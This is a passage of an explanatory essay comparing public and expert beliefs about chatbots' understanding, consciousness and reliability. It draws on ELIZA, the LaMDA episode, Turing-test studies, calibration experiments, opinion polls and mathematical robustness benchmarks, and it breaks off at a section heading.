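Users also had instructions that make their behaviour hard to interpret. According to Weizenbaum's 1967 paper, newcomers had to imagine a problem of the kind people discuss with a psychiatrist, pretend that they were talking to one, and never leave the role. If they left it, the program's replies quickly got worse. A person who confided in the machine while playing a patient was doing what the experimenter asked, so the confiding reveals little about what that person believed.

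Berry and Ciston compared several versions of the famous conversation and concluded that someone had tidied it up before publication. In a copy from March 1965, the user says "He's right" when she agrees that she is unhappy, and hopes to get along with her father. In the 1966 paper, she says "It's true" and hopes to get along with her mother. Berry and Ciston also considered whether the women in the stories were composites or inventions, though in August 2024 they added that they were fairly sure of the secretary's name.

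Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum built ELIZA mainly as a platform for studying how people interpret machines. Weizenbaum's 1966 paper proposed experiments that would provide better evidence. Some users would believe that a person was typing the replies, while researchers made the program worse in a controlled way to find out when users stopped believing this. Others would know from the start that they were talking to a machine, and researchers would ask what the conversation had led them to believe about it.

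Weizenbaum also outlined a paper on such experiments but never carried them out. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital used ELIZA to study two-person conversation in general. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel was interested in how users made sense of a chatbot's replies but never published the work. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how a team recovered the original code and ran it on software that imitates the 1960s computer. The planned experiments are therefore possible again.

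Shrager also describes the illusion in less alarming terms than "delusional thinking". In this account, ELIZA's users were interpreting what they read, as people do all the time, and mistakes are a normal part of interpretation that people usually correct. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who interviewed and observed users, found evidence that fits this account. According to Grand Text Auto (2008), a blog, some of Turkle's subjects worked to keep the illusion going, and others tried to get as much nonsense out of the program as they could. Both groups had to learn something about how it worked. To an observer, a user who carefully types only lines that ELIZA can handle looks exactly like someone who has been taken in.

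### The engineer who believed LaMDA was sentient

In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, was sentient. *Personality testing of large language models* reports his claim as being that LaMDA could perceive and express thoughts and feelings, such as worry, as a human child can. Google and most researchers rejected the claim. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* examined LaMDA using existing criteria for consciousness and treated Lemoine's claim as part of a wider habit, among scholars and journalists, of describing language technology in human terms.

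Lemoine knew far more about software than most chatbot users, so technical training does not always prevent such a belief. But one engineer's case cannot show how common the belief is among engineers or anyone else.

### How conscious do people think ChatGPT is?

For *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (2024), Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US adults in July 2023 how capable ChatGPT was of having subjective experience. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("clearly not an experiencer") to 100. A third chose 1, and the other 67% chose a higher number. People who used ChatGPT more often tended to give higher ratings.

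*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* treats results like this as evidence that conversational AI systems "elicit high attributions of consciousness". The 67% figure shows less than that, because it groups people who chose 5 with people who chose 95. Someone who thinks a conscious chatbot is very unlikely but not impossible could reasonably choose 5. Even the typical AI researcher in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues did not put the chance at zero. The link with use is also ambiguous, because talking to ChatGPT may lead people to see a mind in it, or people who already see a mind in it may enjoy talking to it more.

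The study measures people's beliefs about whether ChatGPT has conscious understanding. There is no accepted test for this, so the study cannot show how many of those beliefs were mistaken. It also examines ChatGPT as it was in 2023, when it could do much less than today's chatbots.

*AI models as consciousness attributors* summarises an earlier survey in which people judged how conscious language models seemed from their dialogue. Whether a model reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotion mattered more than its apparent knowledge, so fluent, knowledgeable text may not be the main reason people see chatbots as conscious. The same feature could also make one reader see more consciousness and another see less.

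*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives "I might be wrong" as an example of a reflective remark. A chatbot that prints this when its answer is doubtful gives users a useful warning. But if the remark also makes the chatbot seem more conscious, a company could correct users' overestimates of how reliable the chatbot is while encouraging them to overestimate how conscious it is.

### Politeness without belief

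People often thank chatbots and say "please" to them, perhaps because they believe there is a mind behind the words. Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney found another explanation long before current chatbots existed. In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), they had people work with a computer and then rate its performance on the same computer, on a different one or on paper.

People who rated the computer on that same computer gave it kinder ratings, much as people are kinder about a teacher when the teacher asks. Yet they denied being polite to a machine. Nass and Moon concluded in a later paper that people apply social rules to computers from habit. Cues such as words and turn-taking trigger the habit, whether or not people believe the computer has feelings.

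The habit may depend on the machine being fairly new. Desktop computers had become ordinary by the time Evelien Heyselaar repeated the experiment for *The CASA Theory No Longer Applies to Desktop Computers* (2023; "CASA" stands for "computers are social actors"), and people showed no such politeness. It is unclear whether the same will happen with chatbots, because they use far more natural language than the computers in either experiment.

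People may also talk about a chatbot's thoughts because doing so helps them use it. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that someone can predict what ChatGPT will say by treating it as a helpful and honest assistant with beliefs and goals. A user who complains that "it thinks I'm writing a novel" may be taking this shortcut, like a chess player who says that a computer wants to exchange queens. Some philosophers go further and argue that if such predictions keep succeeding, that is some reason to think the system has something like beliefs. Either way, researchers cannot tell what users believe about a chatbot just by counting how often they say please and thank you to it.

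### What Turing tests measure

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested whether people who had good reason to be suspicious could tell a program from a person. Each interrogator exchanged typed messages for five minutes with two hidden partners at once, one of each kind, and then had to decide which was the person. The 284 participants were undergraduates and paid online volunteers. If they had guessed, they would have chosen the program about half the time.

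| Program | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with instructions to play a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with the same instructions | 56% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without those instructions | 21% |

Interrogators thus chose GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they chose the real people it was up against. But this depended heavily on instructions telling the model to behave like a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without those instructions, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 only 36% of the time.

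GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, even though it could write essays and working programs while ELIZA could only rearrange the user's sentences. A perfectly fluent reply can count against a program in this test, because people chatting with strangers do not usually write like that. The test therefore measures how well a program imitates a person's manner, and is a poor guide to how much the program understands.

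Nearly a quarter of interrogators judged ELIZA to be human, but they did not necessarily all think it understood them. Some were presumably guessing. In earlier tests, Jones and Bergen found that some interrogators took ELIZA for an uncooperative human because it seemed too bad to be a modern AI system.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc write in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that leading models "now routinely clear the bar of the Turing Test". This is fair for models told to act as a person, but the 21% for GPT-4o shows that it does not follow for a chatbot with its usual manner. In any case, an interrogator who mistakes GPT-4.5 for a human is wrong about who is typing, whereas people who open ChatGPT already know it is a chatbot. The interrogator's mistake is not one of the four kinds of overestimation, because the interrogator has formed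 no opinion about a chatbot's understanding, abilities, reliability or future.

### How far people trust an answer

The clearest experimental evidence of overestimation concerns reliability. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people questions with a language model's explanation of its answer, then asked them to estimate how likely the answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, released between 2022 and 2024. The researchers also measured each model's own confidence, for example from the probability it assigned to the answer it chose.

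A user's confidence in a chatbot's answers can be poorly calibrated, or it can fail to discriminate between right and wrong answers. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. A user who gives each answer an 80% chance of being right is poorly calibrated, because those estimates are 20 percentage points too high on average. If another user says 60% every time, the average matches the model's accuracy, but the user has no discrimination because identical estimates don't help anyone decide which answers to check.

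Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read language models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. The models' own confidence scores were also a better guide to which answers were right than these people's judgments were.

The researchers then changed the length and wording of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's confidence, so that an explanation expressed doubt where the model's score was low, people's confidence became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

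This is close to a direct test of the argument about fluency. Extra text raised people's trust without giving them a better way to judge the answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues similarly argue on theoretical grounds that a chatbot's plausible wording can replace checking, so users have "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment".

The same paper claims that nothing inside a language model separates true continuations from false ones. The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues counts against this, because the models' confidence scores gave some indication of which answers were right. The ordinary explanations that readers saw did not include that information.

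The size of the overconfidence probably depends on the model. If a newer model gets 95 of the same 100 questions right, a user who says 80% is underestimating it. The effect of length is more likely to last, since it comes from how people read. Participants also had to judge questions the researchers picked, while ordinary users often ask about things they partly know and can look up the rest.

### From one answer to other tasks

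In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) studied the kind of generalisation that Brooks's "first law" describes. They showed people how a respondent had done on one question and asked whether the respondent would get another one right. They collected nearly 19,000 examples of these generalisations across 79 tasks from standard benchmarks. The study measures beliefs about a chatbot's present abilities.

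The researchers then compared those beliefs with what language models could do. They assumed that people give a model a question only once they are confident enough that it will answer correctly. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them.

A stronger model can easily cause a worse mistake than a weaker one. Suppose a strong model gives an excellent answer to a legal question about a contract, so the user trusts it to count the days until a deadline in the same contract, and it miscounts. A weaker model would have failed the legal question, and the user would have counted the days without its help.

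Not all of the errors were overestimates of the kind Brooks describes. According to MIT's news office, people changed their opinion of a model more after a wrong answer than after a right one, and they thought success on simple questions had little bearing on harder ones. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people's ordinary ways of generalising work badly on language models, but gives less support to the idea that they always lead to overestimates.

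Vafa and his colleagues used models available by early 2024. Newer models fail at fewer tasks, but the problem would remain for any model that fails where people do not expect it to.

### Are people who know less about AI more impressed by it?

If ignorance leads people to overestimate chatbots, people who know little about AI should rate it most highly. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel (2025) found a less simple pattern in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. In data from several countries and a series of further studies, people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it.

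However, they did not think AI was more capable or more ethical. Tully and her colleagues traced the difference to a sense of magic. People who do not know how a program can write a poem are more likely to feel awe when it does, and the awe makes them want to use it. The link is strongest for tasks that seem to need human qualities. This is close to Brooks's remark about technologies whose workings people do not know, except that the people in these studies wanted to use AI more without believing it could do more.

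Being willing to use a program does not mean overestimating it, so the study does not directly measure any of the four kinds of overestimate. It also seems to conflict with Colombatto and Fleming's finding that more frequent users attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT. But the two studies may have measured different kinds of familiarity, since someone can talk to a chatbot every day without knowing how it works.

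### Does humanlike wording change what people believe?

McDermott, Mitchell and Bender all argue that words borrowed from human psychology encourage people to attribute too much to machines. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such words change people's opinions. Between January and May 2026 they recruited US adults online and gave them seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest what to watch or buy.

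Each set of articles came in two versions with the same content. For instance, one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. The researchers dropped anyone who scored badly on a reading test, which left 815 people. Of these, 97 had read warnings about catastrophic risks from AI instead.

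Hou and colleagues compared the two versions using Bayes factors, which are ratios like the one in the tax example. A factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means the results are five times as probable if wording makes no difference as they are if it does.

When the researchers combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of humanlike wording on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, there was weak evidence of an effect on one measure, whether AI would equal human teachers in 10 to 20 years. The evidence favoured no effect on seven of the other measures and was inconclusive on five. People who read the humanlike version of the articles on language models also did not use more humanlike words when they described a conversation with a chatbot. Two earlier studies by other researchers had found no overall effect of such wording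 on how people judged AI products.

These results count against the idea that changing a few words in the news would quickly correct the public's view of AI. They are much weaker evidence about the ELIZA effect, because participants read about AI systems and did not talk to one. The researchers asked who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, how well safety testing works and whether AI will replace doctors and teachers. They did not ask whether language models understand, think or feel. Of the four kinds of overestimation, their questions are closest to overestimating how fast AI will progress.

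Hou and colleagues had one group read the warnings to show that a single reading session could change opinions at all. Afterwards, that group took a more negative view of AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor above 147,000, and had less faith in safety testing. But on the combined measure of whether AI will replace human workers, the evidence favoured no change even in this group. Since pages of dire warnings did not shift those forecasts in one sitting, it is not surprising that swapping "think" for "mechanisms" did not either. The researchers leave open the possibility that years of reading that machines think and decide could have an effect.

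## How do the public's beliefs about chatbots differ from researchers' beliefs?

Experiments show how a few hundred people judge a chatbot or an article in front of them. Measuring how common a belief is requires an opinion poll, and comparing the public's beliefs with researchers' requires asking both groups the same question. There are many polls of the public and several of researchers, but very few have done this.

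### What people think happens inside a chatbot

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults about AI and released the data. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post that analyses the answers, reports that 86% knew that chatbots write text and answer questions with it. Far fewer knew how. Asked what AI is doing when it responds to a question, people answered as follows:

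| What the AI is doing | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a person in the background writes | 6% |

Of the four options, guessing words is the most accurate description, but the public chose it barely more often than the 25% expected by chance. People were not picking at random, though, since more of them chose the database than the hidden typist. Most had an idea of how a chatbot works, but it was usually wrong. The 21% who chose a script described something fairly close to ELIZA.

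Regular users did no better. Only 27% chose the right answer, and 44% chose the database. This is not very surprising, because a reply looks the same however the software produced it.

People did somewhat better on how AI learns to write. While 39% correctly answered that it read huge amounts of text, 33% thought programmers had written rules for it and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Graduates and frequent users were more likely to answer correctly. Only 28% knew that AI predicts words, so at least 11% of respondents must have known that it learns from text but not that it predicts words. They may imagine that a chatbot stores what it has read and finds the right passage when someone asks.

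Counting the database answer as wrong is slightly unfair to the people who chose it, because many chatbots can now search the web, and a reply based on a web page does involve looking something up. Even then, the model composes the reply from the search results rather than retrieving an exact answer.

### How the database picture misleads people

A user who thinks a chatbot looks up records will trust its citations too much. Suppose the user asks for court rulings about lost luggage and gets one with a name, a date and a page number. Those details would be reassuring if they came from a database, which cannot return a record it does not contain. But a language model can make up equally precise details, as one did for the citations in *Mata v. Avianca*.

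The same user may also give the program too little credit. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a database may not bother to ask it something nobody has asked before, such as why a spreadsheet they built this morning gives the wrong total, because no database contains the answer. They may also assume that a good answer was copied from somewhere. Lin found this combination of errors among people who think of chatbots as search engines. The comparison comes easily because many people use chatbots that way. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025), written for Elon University, reports that 68% of US language-model users surveyed in January 2025 had used a model to find facts quickly, as they would use a search engine.

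*How do people think AI works?* suggests that the database picture may cause many problems with AI misinformation. That is plausible, but its reported results do not test this, because they do not compare how much people with different pictures trust chatbots' answers.

Understanding how a chatbot works also doesn't guarantee that people will trust it the right amount. Someone who learns that a chatbot guesses words may decide that its answers are no better than guesses, which is wrong for many questions. Lin describes a related mistake, taking next-word prediction as proof that a model merely manipulates symbols. Lin calls this the mirror image of believing that models think like humans.

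Simply knowing that chatbots make things up may be more useful. In the Searchlight and Tavern survey, 51% knew that "hallucination" means this, while 21% thought it meant that the AI was creating images in its mind, and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed it. Users did slightly worse than non-users, at 49% against 52%, but the difference is too small to mean much. The question partly tests vocabulary, and some people who got it wrong have presumably noticed that chatbots make mistakes.

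People's beliefs about chatbots also affect how they explain strange replies. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on users who received nonsensical answers. Those with a background in computer science, or a lot of experience with language models, treated the nonsense as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced it of its own accord, which they found uncanny and which made them more afraid of AI in general. Malfunctions, as well as fluency, can therefore lead people to see a mind in a chatbot.

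### How well people think AI thinks

In July 2026 the polling company YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens whether AI currently thinks better or worse than the average person. Of these, 33% said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the public is roughly evenly split.

Opinions varied more when the poll asked about particular kinds of question:

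| Questions that require | AI is better than people | AI is worse than people |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Creativity | 25% | 37% |

One would expect this order from people who think of AI as a database, since a database is good at facts and creates nothing. People who said they used AI a lot rated it higher on all three than people who rarely or never used it. They may have learned from experience what it can do, or they may use it a lot because they already thought highly of it.

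YouGov also asked whether AI thinks better or worse than various people. Among Americans, 30% said it thinks better than the average college professor and 29% said worse. When the comparison was with the average high school student, "better" led "worse" by 27 points. Some of the other answers reflect politics more than beliefs about AI. 52% said that AI thinks better than Donald Trump and 51% said the same about Joe Biden, and supporters of each party were much more likely to rank AI above the other party's supporters than above their own. The poll didn't define "thinking", and people evidently used the word in different ways.

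In the Elon University survey, Rainie asked 500 users how smart language models were compared with themselves. Almost half (49%) said the models were smarter, including 26% who said "a lot smarter". Yet only 39% said the model they used most showed a capacity to think and reason at least some of the time. At least 10% of users therefore considered the models smarter than themselves but did not report even occasional thinking or reasoning in the one they used most, presumably because they took "smart" to mean knowledgeable.

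If so, many of them were right, because a language model can answer questions about far more subjects than any one person can. The same survey found that 40% of users thought their model "acts like it understands them" at least some of the time, but a user could agree with that wording without believing that the model understands them.

Better evidence of misplaced trust is that 23% of these users said they had made a significant mistake or a bad decision by relying on information from a language model. Even this is hard to interpret without knowing how many would say the same about websites, newspapers or their relatives.

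Another problem with polls about "AI" is that respondents may not be thinking of chatbots. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,119 US adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten mentioned chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 7% images and videos. About half did not use chatbots at all. Some of the Americans who rated AI's thinking for YouGov were therefore probably rating something they knew only from the news or films.

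### How far people say they trust the answers

Two polls from 2026 seem to contradict each other about trust in AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 76% of Americans thought they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. In Britain, *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) found that 63% to 70% of respondents, depending on the subject, at least somewhat trusted the accuracy of information from language models about health, law, elections, climate change and public services.

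The contradiction comes mostly from how the pollsters added up the answers. Quinnipiac's 76% combines the 27% who would hardly ever trust AI with the 49% who would trust it some of the time. Another 18% would trust it most of the time and 3% almost all of the time. Adding the 49% to these two groups instead means that 70% of Americans would trust AI at least some of the time, which is close to the British figures. The match is only rough because the questions and countries differ, but headlines could describe the same cautious people as either distrustful or trusting.

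Neither poll can show whether people trust chatbots too much, because neither compared people's trust with how often chatbots' answers were right. Trusting a source some of the time is sensible if it is sometimes wrong and people can tell when. Steyvers and colleagues' experiments suggest that people often cannot tell when a chatbot is wrong.

People's behavior may also differ from what they tell pollsters. Quinnipiac University found that 51% of Americans use AI for research, though only 21% trust it most or almost all of the time. People can use a source they do not fully trust and check what it tells them, so this need not be a contradiction, as Quinnipiac's pollsters called it. Enock and Margetts found that people trusted experts, online searches, and friends and family more than language models on most topics, but trusted language models more than social media and traditional news.

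### What researchers believe

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with language. They split 51% to 49% over whether a text-only model could understand language. When the question allowed the model to learn from images and other data as well, 67% agreed that it could. So for many of these researchers, the obstacle was that a text-only model has no contact with the things words describe.

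Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should. Many respondents complained that this made the questions harder, but no more than 5% rejected any question as ill-posed. Respondents also guessed what share of their colleagues would agree about text-only models. The guesses averaged 49%, so they knew the field was divided.

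The survey ran in May and June 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out. It asked about what was possible rather than what existing models did. Because 37% of respondents had heard about it on Twitter, it may over-represent researchers who liked to debate these questions in public.

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that 303 researchers in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience, cognitive science and other fields completed between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these researchers, 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent, and about 40% thought that future systems built on similar technology would be.

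The researchers largely agreed on what intelligence involves. Between 83% and 86% chose each of generalisation (coping with new kinds of data and situations), adaptability and reasoning, and between 54% and 59% said that current systems lacked each of these. Højer and colleagues also asked respondents which animals and machines on a list were intelligent, and language-model chatbots ranked between ants and amoebas.

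That ranking reflects what kind of thing the researchers think a chatbot is, and it is a poor guide to how difficult a task they would expect one to manage. Researchers who called ants intelligent were more likely thinking of how an animal perceives its surroundings and copes when they change than of tasks like drafting a contract, which nobody thinks an ant could do.

Only 36% of the survey's respondents ticked language understanding as a feature that current systems lack. Højer and colleagues read this as a change since 2022, when the field was evenly split.

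The other 64% did not necessarily believe that chatbots understand language. Some may have left the box empty because they were unsure, and 47% did not tick "embodiment", even though ChatGPT has no body. The 2022 question was also about what a model could do in principle. Still, if nearly all researchers were convinced that chatbots understand nothing, many more than 36% would surely have ticked the box.

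Opinions differed by career stage. About 77% of senior researchers disagreed that current systems were intelligent, while 56% of students and 48% of postdoctoral researchers agreed. The scepticism of Brooks, Wooldridge and Mitchell is therefore more typical of senior researchers than of researchers in general. Senior researchers may have grown more cautious with experience, or they may have kept an older idea of what intelligence requires, but the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Researchers' goals also seem to matter, since the 16% of respondents who wanted to create intelligent technology were more likely than others to say that it already exists.

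Only 29% of researchers called current systems intelligent, whereas 58% of Americans in the YouGov poll said that AI thinks at least as well as the average person. This difference could come from the surveys' different wording or from their timing, since they took place about 18 months apart and the models improved a great deal in between. It could also come from the sample of researchers, most of whom were academics working in Europe or North America.

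### When both groups answer the same questions

Dreksler and colleagues avoided these problems by asking both groups the same questions in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one perceives things and feels pleasure or pain. The survey therefore covers only the conscious sense of understanding.

Of the 9,407 researchers invited by email, 6.2% took part. Such a low response rate could easily distort the results, but the invitation mentioned only that the survey was about AI, so an interest in machine consciousness probably didn't prompt people to reply. The public sample came from an online survey platform and matched the US population on age, sex, ethnicity and politics.

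About half of each group estimated the chance that AI systems already had subjective experience. The median estimate was 1% among researchers and 5% among the public, but opinions varied far more within each group than between them. At least a quarter of each group answered 0%, while a quarter of the researchers answered 10% or more and a quarter of the public answered 25% or more. High answers raised the averages to 12% for researchers and 16% for the public.

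The two groups also had similar expectations. Researchers gave a median chance of 25% that such a system would exist by 2034 and 70% that it would exist by 2100, while the public gave 30% and 60%. The public's median chance that it would never exist was higher, at 25% compared with the researchers' 10%.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked people to guess what the typical researcher and the typical member of the public would say. The researchers' median guess was that the public would put the chance of a conscious AI by 2034 at 50%, but the public's actual figure was 30%. Researchers overestimated their own colleagues' figure by even more, so they did not single out the public as credulous. Still, researchers who worry about how many people believe in conscious machines may be overestimating the number.

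The clearest difference concerned which tasks require experience. Dreksler and colleagues asked whether an AI system would need subjective experience to do various things as well as a skilled human. The table gives the share of each group who said yes:

| Task | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 43% | 68% |
| Act as a fair judge | 33% | 61% |
| Write a complex book | 34% | 56% |
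| Make a film that resonates with people | 30% | 51% |
| Compose evocative music | 27% | 46% |
| Work as a teacher | 23% | 38% |
| Hold a convincing online chat | 21% | 31% |
| Develop a scientific theory | 25% | 31% |

Beliefs like these could matter more as chatbots improve. Suppose someone believes that a good therapist must have feelings, and then gets good advice about a divorce from a chatbot. They might conclude that the chatbot has feelings, for which there is no good evidence, or that the advice was worse than it seemed, which underestimates what the chatbot can do. They could also give up the belief about therapists, but people do not always give up a belief when something contradicts it. Someone who never thought that therapy required feelings can accept that the advice was good.

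Chatbots can probably already hold an online chat convincing enough to meet some people's standard for consciousness. Less than a year after the survey, interrogators in Jones and Bergen's Turing test chose GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they chose real people. Anyone who believed that a convincing chat requires experience, and who accepted that result as convincing, had a reason to conclude that the model was conscious. The public's estimate of AI consciousness could therefore rise simply because chatbots got better at conversation.

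The table does not show which group is right. If a system did a therapist's job without subjective experience, that would prove the job does not require it, but no accepted test could establish that the system had none.

### A comparison that points the other way

In 2025, Loakman and Lin surveyed 76 people who research or develop AI and 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe, for *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026). On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher numbers meant stronger agreement, the specialists averaged 2.22 and the public 1.44 when asked whether AI is "capable of thinking and being conscious". When asked whether AI systems can be creative, they averaged 2.53 and 1.50, and 74% of the public strongly rejected the idea, compared with 32% of the specialists.

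Both groups were sceptical on average, but here the specialists credited AI with more. The veterans' argument suggests the opposite, and Dreksler and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction.

How Loakman and Lin recruited respondents may explain much of this. They used university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people fill in one another's surveys, so the public sample was not representative. Its members were also very hostile to AI, and 83% viewed its present effect on society negatively. People who dislike AI that much may be reluctant to attribute any human quality to it.

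The question also combines thinking and consciousness, so someone who believes that AI thinks but is not conscious has no good way to answer it. If specialists answered mainly about thinking and the public about consciousness, their averages would differ even if the two groups agreed about both.

Dreksler and colleagues' survey deserves more weight because it had a representative public sample and a clear definition. But it found a gap of only 4 percentage points between the public's and researchers' median beliefs about present AI. Together, the two comparisons give little support to the idea that the public generally sees much more of a mind in AI than researchers do. Neither survey asked whether chatbots understand what they say in a sense that doesn't involve consciousness, though most of the researchers' argument is about that kind of understanding.

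### Why hopes for AI are a different matter

The most often quoted gap between experts and the public is much larger. In a Pew Research Center study published in 2025, 73% of AI experts but 23% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. Stanford University's annual AI Index also highlights this difference. Loakman and Lin cite a similar result from the same study, in which 56% of the experts and 17% of the public took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact.

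These figures measure hopes, so they are not evidence that either group rates AI's abilities more highly. Two lorry drivers could give Pew the same gloomy answer even if one thought far more of AI than the other. The first might expect AI to drive lorries superbly and worry about what that will do to the job, while the second might think the software is useless but expect the company to install it anyway.

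The specialists in Loakman and Lin's study rated AI's creativity much higher than the public did, yet 51% of them expected AI's long-term effect on society to be negative. Enock and Margetts also found mixed views in Britain, where 77% of their sample were enthusiastic about the potential benefits of language models and 70% were concerned about the risks, so at least 47% were both.

The experts in the Pew study had written AI publications, and many of them presumably earn their living from the technology. They may be optimistic about jobs partly because AI has been good for their own. A member of the public who expects to gain less from AI could agree with them completely about what chatbots can do and still be pessimistic about jobs.

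## Do chatbots understand less than they seem to?

Polls can measure how many researchers think chatbots understand language, but not whether those researchers are right. The public overestimates chatbots only if chatbots understand less than they seem to. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, yet models released that year still scored lower when researchers reworded easy questions. The answer therefore depends on what "understanding" means, and often on the model and its release date.

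### The octopus on the telegraph line

The best-known argument that language models cannot understand language concerns the link between words and the world. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, another computational linguist, set it out in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies to A. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

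The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a new catapult for coconuts, the octopus can praise the idea, because B used to answer such messages that way. A finds the reply sensible, although the octopus does not know what a coconut is. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them, and the octopus cannot help.

Bender and Koller treat meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is what a speaker uses it to convey. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*. The octopus in their thought experiment has seen only the expressions, which they call "form", so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn what speakers use them to convey.

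The argument has not held up as a forecast of what chatbots would be able to do. When Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, a model from 2019, its replies were useless, but current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. The octopus had read only two people's telegrams, whereas a chatbot's training text contains far more information about the world, including survival guides and accounts of bear attacks.

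Better advice does not refute the claim about meaning, because Bender and Koller could reply that the chatbot still has no idea what a bear is. But many models no longer learn from form alone. Bender and Koller also argued that a model trained on the text of Java programs, but never shown what the programs did with an input, could not learn to run one. Training that rewards a model when its code passes tests connects the code to its effects. Training on images may similarly connect the word "bear" to bears, though less directly.

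### The kiwi problem

Other sceptics have tested whether models can do the same task when its details change. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 school mathematics problems from a popular benchmark into templates. They generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and made another set by adding a clause that sounds relevant but changes nothing. One of these problems reads roughly as follows:

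Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have?

Oliver picks 2 × 44 = 88 kiwis on Sunday, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Five of them are small, but they still count toward the total. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted those five and answered 185.

The scores, in percent, come from October 2024:

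| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama3-8B (instruct version) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers barely affected GPT-4o's accuracy, so it was not just recalling the original answers. Adding the irrelevant clause lowered its accuracy by 32 percentage points. Irrelevant details could mislead even o1-preview, which worked through problems step by step. When a shopping problem gave today's prices and mentioned that they had been 10% lower last year, o1-preview took 10% off the bill. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data" instead of reasoning logically.

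School problems seldom include irrelevant facts, so a reader has some reason to think the small kiwis matter. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not measure how often schoolchildren would make the same mistake.

Their results for new names and numbers are also weaker than they first appeared. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-tested 20 of the 25 models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions tended to contain larger numbers, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight. The paper did not re-test the irrelevant clauses, but the drops in accuracy they caused are much too large to be chance.

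### How newer models handle irrelevant and reworded details

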